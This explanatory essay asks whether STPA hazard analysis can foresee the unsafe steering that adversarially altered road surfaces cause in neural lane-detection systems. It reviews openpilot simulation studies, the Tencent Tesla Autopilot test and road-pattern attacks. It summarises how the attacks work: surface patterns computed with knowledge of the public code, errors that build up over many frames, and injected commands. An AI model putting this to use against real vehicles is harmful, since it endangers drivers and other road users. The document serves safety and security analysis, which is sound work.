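# STPA and Attacks on Learned Lane Detection: Can the Method List the Unsafe Steering Commands an Altered Road Could Cause?

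## STPA and the lane-centering loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause an accident. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems that depend on software and people as much as on hardware. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives commands to a physical process and receives information about it, and its job is to keep the process out of dangerous states. The analyst lists the commands that would be dangerous and then looks for reasons why the controller might give them.

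Lane centering is a driver assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it within its lane. A camera films the road, a neural network estimates where the lane lines run, and a computer steers between them. If the estimate is wrong, the car can steer out of its lane even though every part is working. Worn paint can cause a wrong estimate, and so can someone deliberately altering the road surface. STPA arguably covers both cases because it does not treat component failure as necessary for an accident.

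### Accidents in which nothing has failed

Most older methods of hazard analysis look for failures. In an example from Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018), moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank ruptures under pressure, and fragments fly. An engineer who sees an accident as a chain of events like this will try to break the chain, with a better alloy or a thicker wall, and will estimate how likely each event is.

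Traditional safety analysis takes a system apart, studies the pieces and combines the results. That works if each piece behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and if no feedback loops connect the pieces. Leveson and Thomas grant that these assumptions held well enough for the electromechanical machines of the past. The assumptions are harder to meet with software. Leveson writes in the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) that a program can be perfectly reliable and meet all its requirements, yet still be unsafe because the requirements call for unsafe behavior.

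The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how this happens. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines the moment it touched the ground. It used very sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, but unfolding the legs also triggered them. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 meters up, even though no part had broken.

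Leveson calls such events component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that covers both, accidents happen when a system's controls do not enforce the limits on behavior that safety requires. A broken part is one way this can happen, so STAMP includes the older chain-of-failures model as a special case. STPA is the procedure that Leveson and her colleagues built on this theory.

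### From camera image to steering and back

The lane-centering loop begins with a camera image. Software crops the image to the road ahead and passes it to the lane detection model, the neural network that estimates lane lines. The network typically marks points along each line, and another routine fits curves through them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains that many of these networks also use information from earlier frames, because lane lines change little from one frame to the next and memory makes the estimate steadier.

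The system uses the estimated lines to compute a reference trajectory, the path it will try to follow. This path usually runs down the middle of the lane. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied STPA to a generic design in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a US government study. They point out that on a bend the path may lie closer to the inside line, where human drivers tend to go. The system compares the car's position and heading with the path and calculates the correction. Many designs do this with model predictive control, which uses a simplified model of the car's motion to find the steering that will follow the path most closely within set limits.

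The steering moves toward the chosen angle in small steps. In the production system that Sato and colleagues examined, the controller acts a hundred times a second and can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees each time, or 25 degrees a second. One misread frame therefore has little effect, and an error has to persist to move the car very far.

The car then moves, and the camera films a slightly different piece of road, which closes the loop. A small error to the right turns the car to the right, and the next image comes from a position further right, where the lines may be easier or harder to read. A lane detection model's score on stored photographs is therefore only a limited guide to how a car will drive. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) reproduces this loop frame by frame. It starts from a human driver's recorded steering angle, then uses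 a standard simplified model of vehicle motion to calculate how the car moves.

Designs differ in how much of this work the network does, and openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver assistance software, has moved more of it into the network over time. Researchers use openpilot in most of the public experiments on lane centering. Its network used to output a left line, a right line and a predicted driving path. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes how the planner averaged the three, weighting them by the network's confidence scores. When the scores for the lines were low, the result was closer to the predicted path. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) reports that by version 0.8.13 the network output the target trajectory itself, and conventional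 controllers turned it into steering. An engineer could inspect the step that turned lines into a path in the older design, but that step is inside the network in the newer one.

Lane keeping assist is a simpler system than lane centering and acts only when the car nears the edge of the lane. Both depend on the same few quantities. *OpenLKA* (2025), an open dataset of lane keeping assist in production cars, includes the distance to each lane line, the curvature of the road and the steering angle. In one sample entry, a car travels at about 31 meters per second (110 km/h), with the left line 1.7 meters away and the right line 1.6. The lane is thus about 3.3 meters wide, so a car 1.8 meters wide driving down the middle would have about 75 centimeters to spare on either side.

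### The driver as second controller

The driver's duties in a car with lane centering depend on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale that regulators and carmakers use, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both at once, typically by combining lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), a terminology sheet from AAA and Consumer Reports, states that a driver using this combination must supervise constantly and remains responsible for driving. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions, and the driver doesn't have to watch the road while it does.

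David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), observes in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that drivers find it harder to stay focused as automation becomes more sophisticated and reliable. Some cars therefore monitor the driver, using steering-wheel torque or an inward-facing camera, and switch lane centering off if the driver seems to have stopped paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that it has investigated many crashes of cars with driving automation features since a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Supervised cars also seem unlikely to be a passing stage. Huang (2026) reports in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+"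 systems, which imitate the performance of Level 3.

STPA includes the driver in the analysis. The car has two controllers, the driver and the automatic lane-centering system, and either can give a steering command that takes the car out of the lane or fail to give one that would keep it in.

### Four steps and a worn lane line

Suppose a car with lane centering is traveling along a straight road with a paved shoulder to the right of its lane, and the line between lane and shoulder has worn away. The lane detection model fits its right-hand curve to the outer edge of the shoulder, 1.6 meters too far out. If the reference trajectory runs midway between the two estimated lines, it shifts right by half the error, or 80 centimeters. In a lane 3.3 meters wide, that shift puts the car's right wheels over the place where the line used to be. This example is invented, but the situation is ordinary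 and involves no attack or component malfunction.

STPA begins with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as injury or damage to the car. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. "The car leaves its lane while lane centering is on" is a hazard by this definition. The worn line is not a hazard, because the car's designers do not control road markings. Nor is "the lane detection model makes an error", because it names a component and a cause. Leveson and Thomas insist on keeping causes out of the hazards because an analyst who includes them at the outset tends to overlook less obvious ones later. Negating the hazard gives a safety constraint, which here is that the car must stay in its lane while lane centering is on.

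Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Controllers with more authority are placed higher. The driver is at the top and can switch lane centering on and off or take the wheel. The lane-centering controller is below the driver and commands the steering, and the car on the road is at the bottom. Camera images, speed and steering angle travel back up as feedback. Each controller has a process model, which is what it believes about the thing it controls and its surroundings. A computer's "beliefs" are stored estimates, such as the position of the right lane line. A driver has beliefs in a more literal sense, and the handbook's term for this is a mental model.

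The neural network's place in this diagram is less obvious than it looks. Becker and colleagues assign lane detection to the sensors, which send the lane boundaries to a control module that computes the path. This division fits the older openpilot fairly well but fits version 0.8.13 badly, because a network that outputs the trajectory is already doing part of the controller's work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a company's internal use of AI coding agents. They concede that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and arrive at different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to make such judgments open to inspection.

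The third step identifies unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, and the method recognizes four ways for this to happen. Applied to lane centering, they might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller gives no steering command when the car is heading for the lane edge on a bend. |
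| Given | The controller gives a rightward steering command when the car is already close to the right edge of a straight lane. |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller gives the steering command for a bend after the car has run wide. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps steering for a bend after the road has straightened. |

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as "provably complete". For commands that vary in degree, such as steering, the "given" category has to include commands that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. But the claim of completeness covers only the kinds of unsafe command, and a UCA also needs a context. The analyst has to choose the context variables, which are the conditions that determine whether a command is safe. Distance to the lane edge is one, and road curvature is probably another.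 The analyst cannot tell from the four categories when the list of conditions is long enough.

The worn line produces the UCA in the table's second row, a rightward command close to the right edge. The UCA's wording includes neither the paint nor the controller's belief about the lane, because the handbook requires the context to describe the true state of the world. "The controller steers right when it wrongly believes the lane is wider" would be an error, because it puts a cause in the description of the command. A rightward command at the right edge is therefore the same UCA whether the network misread worn paint, low sun or a surface that somebody had altered, and an analyst can write it down without having thought of any of these causes.

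At this stage, STPA also lists a steering command as unsafe even if an attentive driver might correct it in time, because the analysis is based on the worst case.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe how a UCA could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Working backward from the UCA, the analyst considers whether the controller failed, its control algorithm was inadequate, another controller sent it an unsafe instruction, or its process model was wrong. Here the process model is wrong because it places the right lane line 1.6 meters too far out. If the analyst treats the network as part of the sensor, this error came from incorrect feedback to the controller. If the network is part of the controller, the controller misinterpreted a good camera image. In both cases, the network misidentified the edge of the shoulder as a lane line because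 the paint was missing.

In the older openpilot design, worn paint might well lower the network's confidence in the right line, and the car's path would then depend more on the path the network predicts. That helps only if the predicted path is better than the detected line, and both come from the same network processing the same image.

Loss scenarios also cover safe commands that the car fails to carry out properly. The controller may detect the lane correctly and command the car to steer left, but the steering responds too slowly or the tires slide on ice. Not taking over while the car crosses the line is also a UCA, in this case by the driver. A likely cause is a mental model in which lane centering is still tracking the lane.

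The handbook requires the analyst to keep asking why until the wrong feedback has an explanation, because engineers cannot prevent a problem they have not explained. In its example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not come on at landing because the brake controller receives no indication of touchdown. The possible reasons it lists include wheels that skim over a wet runway, a delay from signal filtering and a landing in a crosswind, and it leaves the list open with "Etc." An engineer can find these reasons by thinking about how wheel sensors work.

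A neural network makes that "Etc." harder to fill in. An analyst can think of worn paint because every driver has seen it. But a network learns its behavior from examples, so it contains no written rule that the analyst could use to find the other images that would lead to the same mistake.

### When someone alters the road

Some of those images are adversarial inputs, which people design to make a learned model give a wrong output. A physical-world attacker alters what the car's sensors detect without access to its electronics, and researchers have misled both a Tesla and openpilot this way. Leveson and Thomas think that security requires little extra from the analyst. At each point in their fourth step, the analyst considers "one additional possibility" by asking how an adversary could tamper with the feedback or command.

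Car safety engineering classifies hazards differently, by whether something has malfunctioned. Functional safety (ISO 26262) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF (ISO 21448), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as the worn line. A line that somebody has altered on purpose also involves no malfunction, but neither definition includes intent.

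There is some dispute about how thorough STPA is in practice. Leveson and Thomas say that because STPA includes software and human operators, it covers all potential causal factors, where a causal factor is any single contributor to a UCA. They add that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found everything those methods found and much more. These claims come from the people who developed and teach the method.

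Users with less at stake have had a more mixed experience. Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, analyzed an experimental electric car built to coordinate its driving with other vehicles by radio. They identified nine control loops and, in two workshops with engineers who knew the car, 98 UCAs. They found this stage well structured and easy to follow, and they could see clearly how complete it was. The search for causes took the most time. Even with lists of common causes, it resembled a brainstorming session that stopped when nobody could think of anything more. They concluded that its completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination, which is the same complaint engineers make about the older methods.

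That analysis was done by one team on one prototype, while the car's makers were still changing its design. But the split the team found also applies to an altered road. It is easy to write down a rightward steering command at the right edge of the lane as unsafe, but no engineer in the workshop may have imagined the particular pattern on the asphalt that leads a neural network to cause it. This raises two questions about STPA. Can it list the unsafe steering commands that a misled lane detection model could cause? And can it list what might mislead the model?

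## openpilot: testing STPA's unsafe contexts in simulation

An analyst can list unsafe steering commands and their contexts on paper, but the list alone provides no evidence that those contexts are the ones that matter. Researchers at the University of Virginia looked for such evidence in simulation. They fed openpilot false data or gave the simulated car wrong commands, sometimes in contexts identified using STPA and sometimes at random moments. If the STPA contexts are well chosen, errors in them should lead to hazards more often than errors at random moments.

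### Context tables and fault injection

The Virginia researchers took their contexts from a context table. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012), Thomas criticized the ad hoc way people were applying STPA and proposed a stricter procedure. The analyst combines the possible values of the variables in the controller's process model into contexts, then asks for each context whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) presents context tables, one for each command, as the formal alternative to describing a context in words.

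The *STPA Primer* reports that Leveson's group always found missing entries when it applied the procedure to its own earlier tables. The primer describes the procedure as complete only for the conditions the analyst considers. Engineers can still leave out an important condition or misjudge whether a command is unsafe in a given context, and the primer describes misjudgment as the more likely mistake. Both mistakes seem to occur in the openpilot work.

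Fault injection means deliberately putting errors into a running system to see what happens. Homa Alemzadeh, a co-author of both Virginia studies, had already combined it with STPA on a surgical robot. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), which Leveson co-wrote, used the causes STPA had identified to choose where in the software to inject each fault, which variable to change and what condition would trigger it. Most of the 2,146 experiments produced no visible effect or crashed the system before it could log one. Such low yields are a reason to time faults carefully.

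### False sensor data in 2018

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) studied openpilot 0.4.2, an early version that combined adaptive cruise control with automated steering. The paper calls the steering lane keeping assist, although it worked continuously to hold the car in the middle of the lane. The paper defines three accidents and a hazard that could lead to each. Following too closely could cause a collision with the car ahead. Stopping with no vehicle ahead could cause congestion or a collision from behind. Leaving the lane could cause a collision with another vehicle or a roadside object.

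The study's control structure contains the driver, the openpilot controller and the car. The controller receives data from the radar, the camera and the car's speed and steering sensors. Its process model holds the distance to the car ahead, the difference in speed between the two cars, the car's own speed, the steering angle and the path. The experiments did not include the driver.

The published context table covers accelerating and decelerating. It uses headway time, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. At 60 mph, a gap of 54 meters gives a headway of two seconds. Rubaiyat and colleagues treated roughly two to three seconds as the safe minimum.

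| Command | Headway | Closing in on the car ahead? | Hazard if withheld | Hazard if given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Short | No | None | None |
| Accelerate | Short | Yes | None | Following too closely |
| Accelerate | Long | No | Needless stop | None |
| Accelerate | Long | Yes | None | Following too closely |
| Decelerate | Short | No | None | None |
| Decelerate | Short | Yes | Following too closely | None |
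| Decelerate | Long | No | None | Needless stop |
| Decelerate | Long | Yes | Following too closely | None |

The researchers then corrupted the controller's input data. They added rain, fog, snow, dirt or blur to the camera images, changed their contrast or brightness, or altered the vision software's lane positions. They also added noise to the radar data, hid real vehicles from it or inserted phantom ones, and falsified the car's speed and steering angle. In the guided runs, a fault began when the car entered a context from the table and ended when the car left it. In the random runs, a fault began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the run. The researchers did 5,640 runs of each kind. In each run, the car started at 60 mph and followed another car that behaved in one of five ways.

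In the guided runs, the context required to activate a fault arose only 3,678 times, and 1,316 of the activated faults led to a hazard. Hazard coverage, the share of activated faults that end in a hazard, was therefore 35.8%. In the random runs every fault was activated, and 1,634 (29.0%) led to a hazard. Rubaiyat and colleagues concluded that guided injection was better but called for more experiments. Guided injection did worse per run, however, because only 23% of all guided runs produced a hazard.

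The results for individual faults are mixed too. Each method had 200 runs with rain on the camera image, and the number of hazards was almost the same, 130 with guided timing and 135 with random timing. The percentage of activated faults that led to a hazard was higher with guided timing, 93% compared with 68%, because it leaves out 60 guided runs in which the unsafe context never arose. Random timing had higher coverage for radar noise, hidden vehicles and false steering angles.

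A more basic problem for steering is that the contexts that triggered the faults used only the distance to the car ahead and the two cars' speeds, not the car's position in its lane. A lane detection fault might therefore begin because the gap ahead was short, whether or not the car was near the lane edge. This makes the higher coverage for these faults weak evidence that STPA had found the dangerous moments for steering. Rubaiyat and colleagues suggest that faults with random timing sometimes had too little time to do harm, which could by itself explain the difference in coverage.

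The vision software was also a substitute, because openpilot's own was not open source and its desktop simulator assumed an endless straight lane with the car always in the middle. The researchers built a simple detector with a small neural network that decided whether a patch of the image contained a lane marking. It processed recorded road images, which the software shifted sideways as the simulated car moved. Rain and snow often made the car leave its lane, while fog and blur almost never did, but these results are weak evidence of how openpilot's own network would behave.

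The test that put wrong lane positions directly into openpilot's controller is more informative because it did not depend on how the detector processed an image. In guided runs, 539 of the 540 activated faults of this type led to a hazard, so the controller evidently had little protection against a wrong lane estimate. Across all fault types, about 30% of the hazards in guided runs occurred without any alert to the driver.

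### Wrong commands at the lane edge in 2022

Four years later, the Virginia group added lane position to the table. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) ran openpilot 0.8.9 with CARLA, a driving simulator. Their table has two rules for speed and two for steering. Steering right is unsafe when the car is within 10 centimeters of the right edge of its lane and moving faster than a threshold between 20 and 35 mph. The rule for steering left mirrors it. The rule for steering right is essentially the UCA derived from the worn lane line, with numerical limits added.

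The attacker in this study had access to the car's electronics and changed openpilot's commands. Such an attacker is much more powerful than one who can only alter the physical world, and the attack bypasses lane detection, so the car would leave its lane even if the network estimated the lane correctly throughout.

The researchers compared several ways of timing the wrong commands, which included acceleration, braking, steering and combinations of them:

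| Start | Duration | Size of command | Runs | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 14,400 | 39.8% |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 1,440 | 53.5% |
| Set by context | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | Fixed | 1,440 | 26.9% |
| Set by context | Set by context | Fixed | 1,440 | 76.6% |
| Set by context | Set by context | Varied | 1,440 | 83.4% |

Runs without any wrong commands produced no hazards. The paper's main comparison is between 83.4% and 39.8%, but those two sets of runs differ in both the size and the timing of the commands. With the size held fixed, the figures are 76.6% and 39.8%. That difference is still large, and it is much better evidence for the context table than the 2018 results.

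When the context set the start of a wrong command but its duration was random, only 26.9% of runs led to a hazard, fewer than when both were random, so the results don't show that the right starting moment is enough. Duration clearly mattered, since in a sample of the acceleration runs, a wrong command had to begin within a critical period and then last at least 1.5 seconds to cause a hazard. STPA's fourth category, commands stopped too soon or applied too long, covers duration, but the four rules don't include it. However, duration doesn't explain why starting in a supposedly dangerous context led to fewer hazards than starting at random, because the range of durations was the same in both cases.

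The steering results show a gap in the table. When commands had a fixed size, wrong steering to the right led to a hazard in all 240 runs, and wrong steering to the left did so in 78% of them. When commands varied, the rate fell to 38% for the left and stayed at 100% for the right. Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance in the fixed-size runs to the road. The car was traveling around a left-hand bend in a lane close to the right guardrail, so a push to the right took it toward the outside of the bend. The two steering rules treat left and right identically because their context variables include neither curvature nor the guardrail, which looks like the omission the primer warns about.

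The simulated driver prevented none of the steering hazards. The driver noticed anything abnormal within a hundredth of a second, but took 2.5 seconds to act, and then braked. When only the steering command was wrong, the hazard came after 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, so the assumed reaction time made this result almost inevitable. Wrong acceleration commands of fixed size took longer to cause a hazard, and the driver prevented the original hazard in 83% of runs. In two thirds of the runs, however, the intervention led to a new hazard. A car that stops in the middle of a lane, for example, can be hit from behind.

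On a real car, openpilot's commands pass through Panda, an interface device that checks whether they are within set limits. The simulation did not run these checks, and it had no automatic emergency braking or system for detecting intruders in the car's network. The hazard rates therefore do not show how often the same commands would endanger a real car.

### Putting the safeguards back

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added some of what the 2022 study lacked. Several of them had also worked on that study. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a different simulator, reproduced Panda's checks, added automatic emergency braking and had the simulated driver steer back toward the middle of the lane. They also moved the error to the output of openpilot's neural network. When the car reached a certain stretch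 of road, they changed the curvature in that output by an amount based on Sato and colleagues' study of altered roads. This imitates the effect of an altered road on the network without testing a road surface.

Without safeguards, every run with a curvature error ended with the car out of its lane or in a side collision. Different safeguards prevented 40% to 53% of these accidents. A driver who reacted in 2.5 seconds prevented 48% alone and 46% with Panda's checks, so the checks made no visible difference. One would expect this from STPA, because Panda's checks compare a command with fixed limits, and a steering command can be well within those limits and still be wrong for the car's position on the road.

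Emergency braking alone prevented about 40% of the accidents, although it is meant to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. It worked because the car was approaching another vehicle and braked for it, stopping before leaving the lane. On an empty road, it presumably would not have helped.

A driver who responded in one second prevented 78% of the accidents from curvature errors, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. The finding that drivers cannot prevent steering hazards therefore applies to the fast-developing hazards and slow driver of the 2022 simulation, and may not hold more widely.

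The safeguards could also interfere with each other. When the curvature error was combined with a false distance to the car ahead, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but only 50% to 52% with Panda's checks and emergency braking added. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver, but that cannot fully explain it, because the driver with Panda's checks and no emergency braking prevented only 38%. Each safeguard is another controller in the loop, so an analyst using STPA would have to examine how their commands combine.

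All of this took place in simulation, with a driver who followed fixed rules. Real drivers may be distracted, or may notice the car drifting before any warning sounds.

### From the wrong command back to the road

The experiments give moderate support to the idea that a context table can predict when a wrong command is dangerous. The support comes mainly from the 2022 study, and only from runs in which the context also set the duration. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect for cruise control, with 28.6 times as many hazards when the context set the timing as when the timing was random. However, its table treats accelerating toward a distant car ahead as harmless, while the 2018 table counts it as hazardous. Alemzadeh co-wrote both papers, so tables from the same researcher can differ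 on whether a command is unsafe.

The tables also judge each moment separately, which works poorly for a misled lane detection model. By the 2022 rules, a slight rightward command in the middle of the lane is safe. If the error persists, the car drifts until it is within 10 centimeters of the edge, and the same command becomes unsafe. In the 2025 simulations, the error began at a place on the road rather than when the car neared the lane edge, and without safeguards every run ended in an accident. An analyst who watched only for wrong commands near the edge would notice the problem late. Zhou and colleagues allow for this in their general definition, under which a sequence of commands is unsafe if it eventually leads to a hazard, but their four rules describe single moments.

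The researchers could not use any of these tables to work out what would make lane detection fail. In 2018, they used the table to decide when to corrupt the camera image, but they chose rain, fog and the other effects from their knowledge of driving and from earlier work on testing neural networks. In 2022, they bypassed lane detection, and in 2025, they took the size of the error from earlier experiments by others.

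The fourth step of STPA, the search for loss scenarios, is supposed to supply the causes. Zimmermann's master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems* (2022), carries out all four steps on openpilot. The analysis includes unsafe steering commands and 19 loss scenarios. Seven of the scenarios are physical failures, such as a broken cable, and six concern alerts to the driver. Three concern calculated steering, and in these the information is missing, arrives late or stops too soon. None of them covers the network delivering a wrong path on time, as it does when an altered road misleads it.

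Zimmermann concluded that STPA finds generic weaknesses in neural networks but does not adequately cover the cases that can arise inside them. Those cases are numerous and depend on how the network was trained, so an analysis is likely to miss some. This was one student's analysis, and a more experienced analyst would probably have included a wrong path among the scenarios, though perhaps not the road surfaces that could cause it.

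## Altered road surfaces: the Tesla test of 2019 and the openpilot study of 2021

The Virginia researchers put errors directly into openpilot's data and commands. Testing whether a road surface can cause such errors requires altering the surface, or at least the camera's image of it, and tracing the effect through to the steering. Security researchers did this with a Tesla in 2019, and Sato and colleagues did it with openpilot in a study they presented in 2021.

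### A Tesla in the oncoming lane

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes tests of Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, running 2018 software. The lane tests examined Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that centers the car in its lane.

Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to stop Autopilot from detecting a real lane line. They succeeded, but only with an alteration so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice it. They concluded that Autopilot recognized real lines well in good conditions, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly hidden lines.

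It was easier to make the network detect a line that did not exist than to hide a real one. In an intersection with no lane lines, Autopilot treated small markings on the ground as a lane line and steered the car into the oncoming lane. Both results may have the same explanation. A network that has learned to detect a line from a few worn fragments is probably also more likely to detect a line in markings that are not part of one.

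The lab found that the car relied entirely on camera-based lane recognition for its steering decisions. It argued that a car able to recognize an oncoming lane would have ignored the false line. In STPA's terms, the controller's process model lacked the direction of traffic in the lane ahead. An analyst could find that omission without knowing about the markings, because steering into an oncoming lane is an obvious unsafe control action.

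The lab described a successful demonstration but gave no success rate. Sato and colleagues also point out that lane centering is designed for roads with lane lines, so the test fell outside the conditions that Autopilot was meant to handle. Tesla called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to. That makes the driver the safeguard against a misled lane detection model, and this safeguard works only if the driver has time to act.

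### Out of the lane in under a second

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered road moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for a driver's reaction time to a road hazard. On a highway, the car had to drift 73.5 centimeters sideways, which matches the gap between the lane line and the side of a 2.13-meter-wide vehicle centered in a 3.6-meter lane. On a local road, where lanes are narrower, 28.5 centimeters was enough.

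The 2021 study assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system, which is realistic for openpilot because its code is public. The researchers used that knowledge to compute a pattern for part of the road surface that would bend the network's estimate of the lane lines. They left the real lines unchanged, so a person would still recognize the true lane.

The main experiment in the 2021 openpilot study used 80 scenarios from recordings of real drives. The researchers added the pattern to the recorded images by computer and used a model of the car's motion to calculate how each steering command would change the next image. One version of the pattern took the car out of its lane in 97.5% of the scenarios, and two others did so in all of them. When the attack succeeded, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average.

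At that speed, an average driver would still be reacting when the car crossed the line. Even a driver who responded in one second would be slightly late, although such a driver prevented 78% of the accidents from curvature errors in the 2025 simulations. The errors in those simulations were probably gentler, since Chen and colleagues changed the steering angle by up to 10 degrees, while Sato and colleagues measured an intended angle of more than 23 degrees in one test. However, the 2.5-second figure includes the time to notice a hazard as well as respond to it, and a driver with both hands on the wheel might resist an unexpected turn sooner.

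If the road looked suspicious, drivers could also take over before the altered surface began to affect the steering. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter chose to take over that early.

Adding a pattern to an image by computer doesn't test the effects of printing, lighting or the camera. To check these, the researchers pointed openpilot's camera device at a printed one-twelfth-scale model of a road. With the altered surface, openpilot's target steering angle was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. Without it, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect persisted in 12 lighting conditions. The camera stood still, so the test covered the network's response to an image but not how the car's movement changes the next image.

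The 2021 study tested the complete loop only in a driving simulator, with openpilot 0.6.6. The car crashed in all 360 runs, hitting a concrete barrier on a simulated highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. The runs covered 18 starting positions in each setting. The car typically steered toward the middle of its lane first, as it should, then turned left when the altered surface took effect. The simulation left out lane departure warning, collision warning and automatic braking.

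openpilot was the only production system that the researchers could test, because the others are not open source. They did try three openpilot networks with different designs, and the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against each. A pattern computed for one network worked on another in 63% of cases on average. *WIP* (2022), a work-in-progress paper on the robustness of lane detection models, connected four types of model to openpilot's steering control and found that each type had different weaknesses. A white line drawn on the road was enough to mislead several of them. Engineers who knew exactly which surfaces mislead one network would therefore have only a rough guide to the next.

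### How small errors accumulate

The limit on how fast the steering can turn makes a single wrong image almost harmless. Even if the network misreads one image so badly that the controller commands a 90-degree turn, the steering moves by no more than 1.25 degrees before the next image arrives a twentieth of a second later. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph, the car drifts sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters in that time.

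To take the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds, the error has to steer the car in the same direction through about 18 images. Each wrong command adds to the steering angle, a larger angle turns the car faster, and the further the car has turned, the faster it moves sideways. If the speed is constant and the steering angle grows at its maximum rate, the drift grows with roughly the cube of time. With the study's figures, the drift is less than a millimeter after a tenth of a second and about 80 centimeters after a full second.

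Because the camera moves with the car, the steering caused by one network error also affects the next error. To measure this effect, Sato and colleagues computed a second pattern for single images, ignoring how the attack would move the car. When both patterns covered the same area of road, the original succeeded in every scenario and the single-image pattern in half of them. A drawn white line, representing the kind of marking used in the Tesla test, succeeded in 54% of scenarios.

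This fits Leveson's description of a component interaction accident. The camera produced a good image, the controller followed the path it received, and the steering stayed within its limits. No part had broken, and although the network's output was wrong, no single output was wrong enough to matter on its own. An engineer who tested the network one image at a time and the steering one command at a time could find both acceptable.

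### The warnings in ten real-car trials

Sato and colleagues installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph along a little-used dead-end road. They replaced the lane detection model's output with false output from their simulation, rather than altering the road surface, and placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane to represent obstacles. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the false output, five times with its front and five times with its side. It hit nothing in ten trials without the false output.

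These trials therefore tested the rest of the car and not the network. They also left the loop incomplete, because output taken from a simulation does not respond to the real car's position. Their main value is in what they revealed about the other driver assistance functions, which were switched on throughout:

| Function | Supplied by | What it did in the ten trials | Explanation in the study |
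|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | openpilot | Never warned | It used the same false lane estimate as the steering |
| Adaptive cruise control | openpilot | Did not slow the car | It detected no vehicle ahead |
| Forward collision warning | Toyota | Warned five times, on average 0.46 seconds before impact | The warning came too late for a driver to react |
| Automatic emergency braking | Toyota | Never braked | It may act only when a collision is extremely likely |

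A lane departure warning is supposed to alert the driver when the car drifts over a line. Here it relied on the same lane detection as the steering, so an error that sent the car over the line also kept the warning from sounding. A driver who expects a warning could reasonably take its absence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

An analyst using STPA can find that the missing warning and the wrong steering command have the same cause by tracing the feedback to the warning and the steering controller back to its source. Without this step, the analyst could easily count the warning as an independent safeguard, because the control structure may show the two as separate boxes. Tracing the feedback doesn't require any knowledge of neural networks or how they can be misled.

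Toyota's collision warning and braking did not depend on openpilot's lane estimate, but they respond to an imminent collision, not to leaving the lane. On an empty road, they would have had nothing to detect until the car approached something outside its lane. The braking system might also have responded sooner to a metal or concrete obstacle than to the cardboard, which reflects radar poorly.

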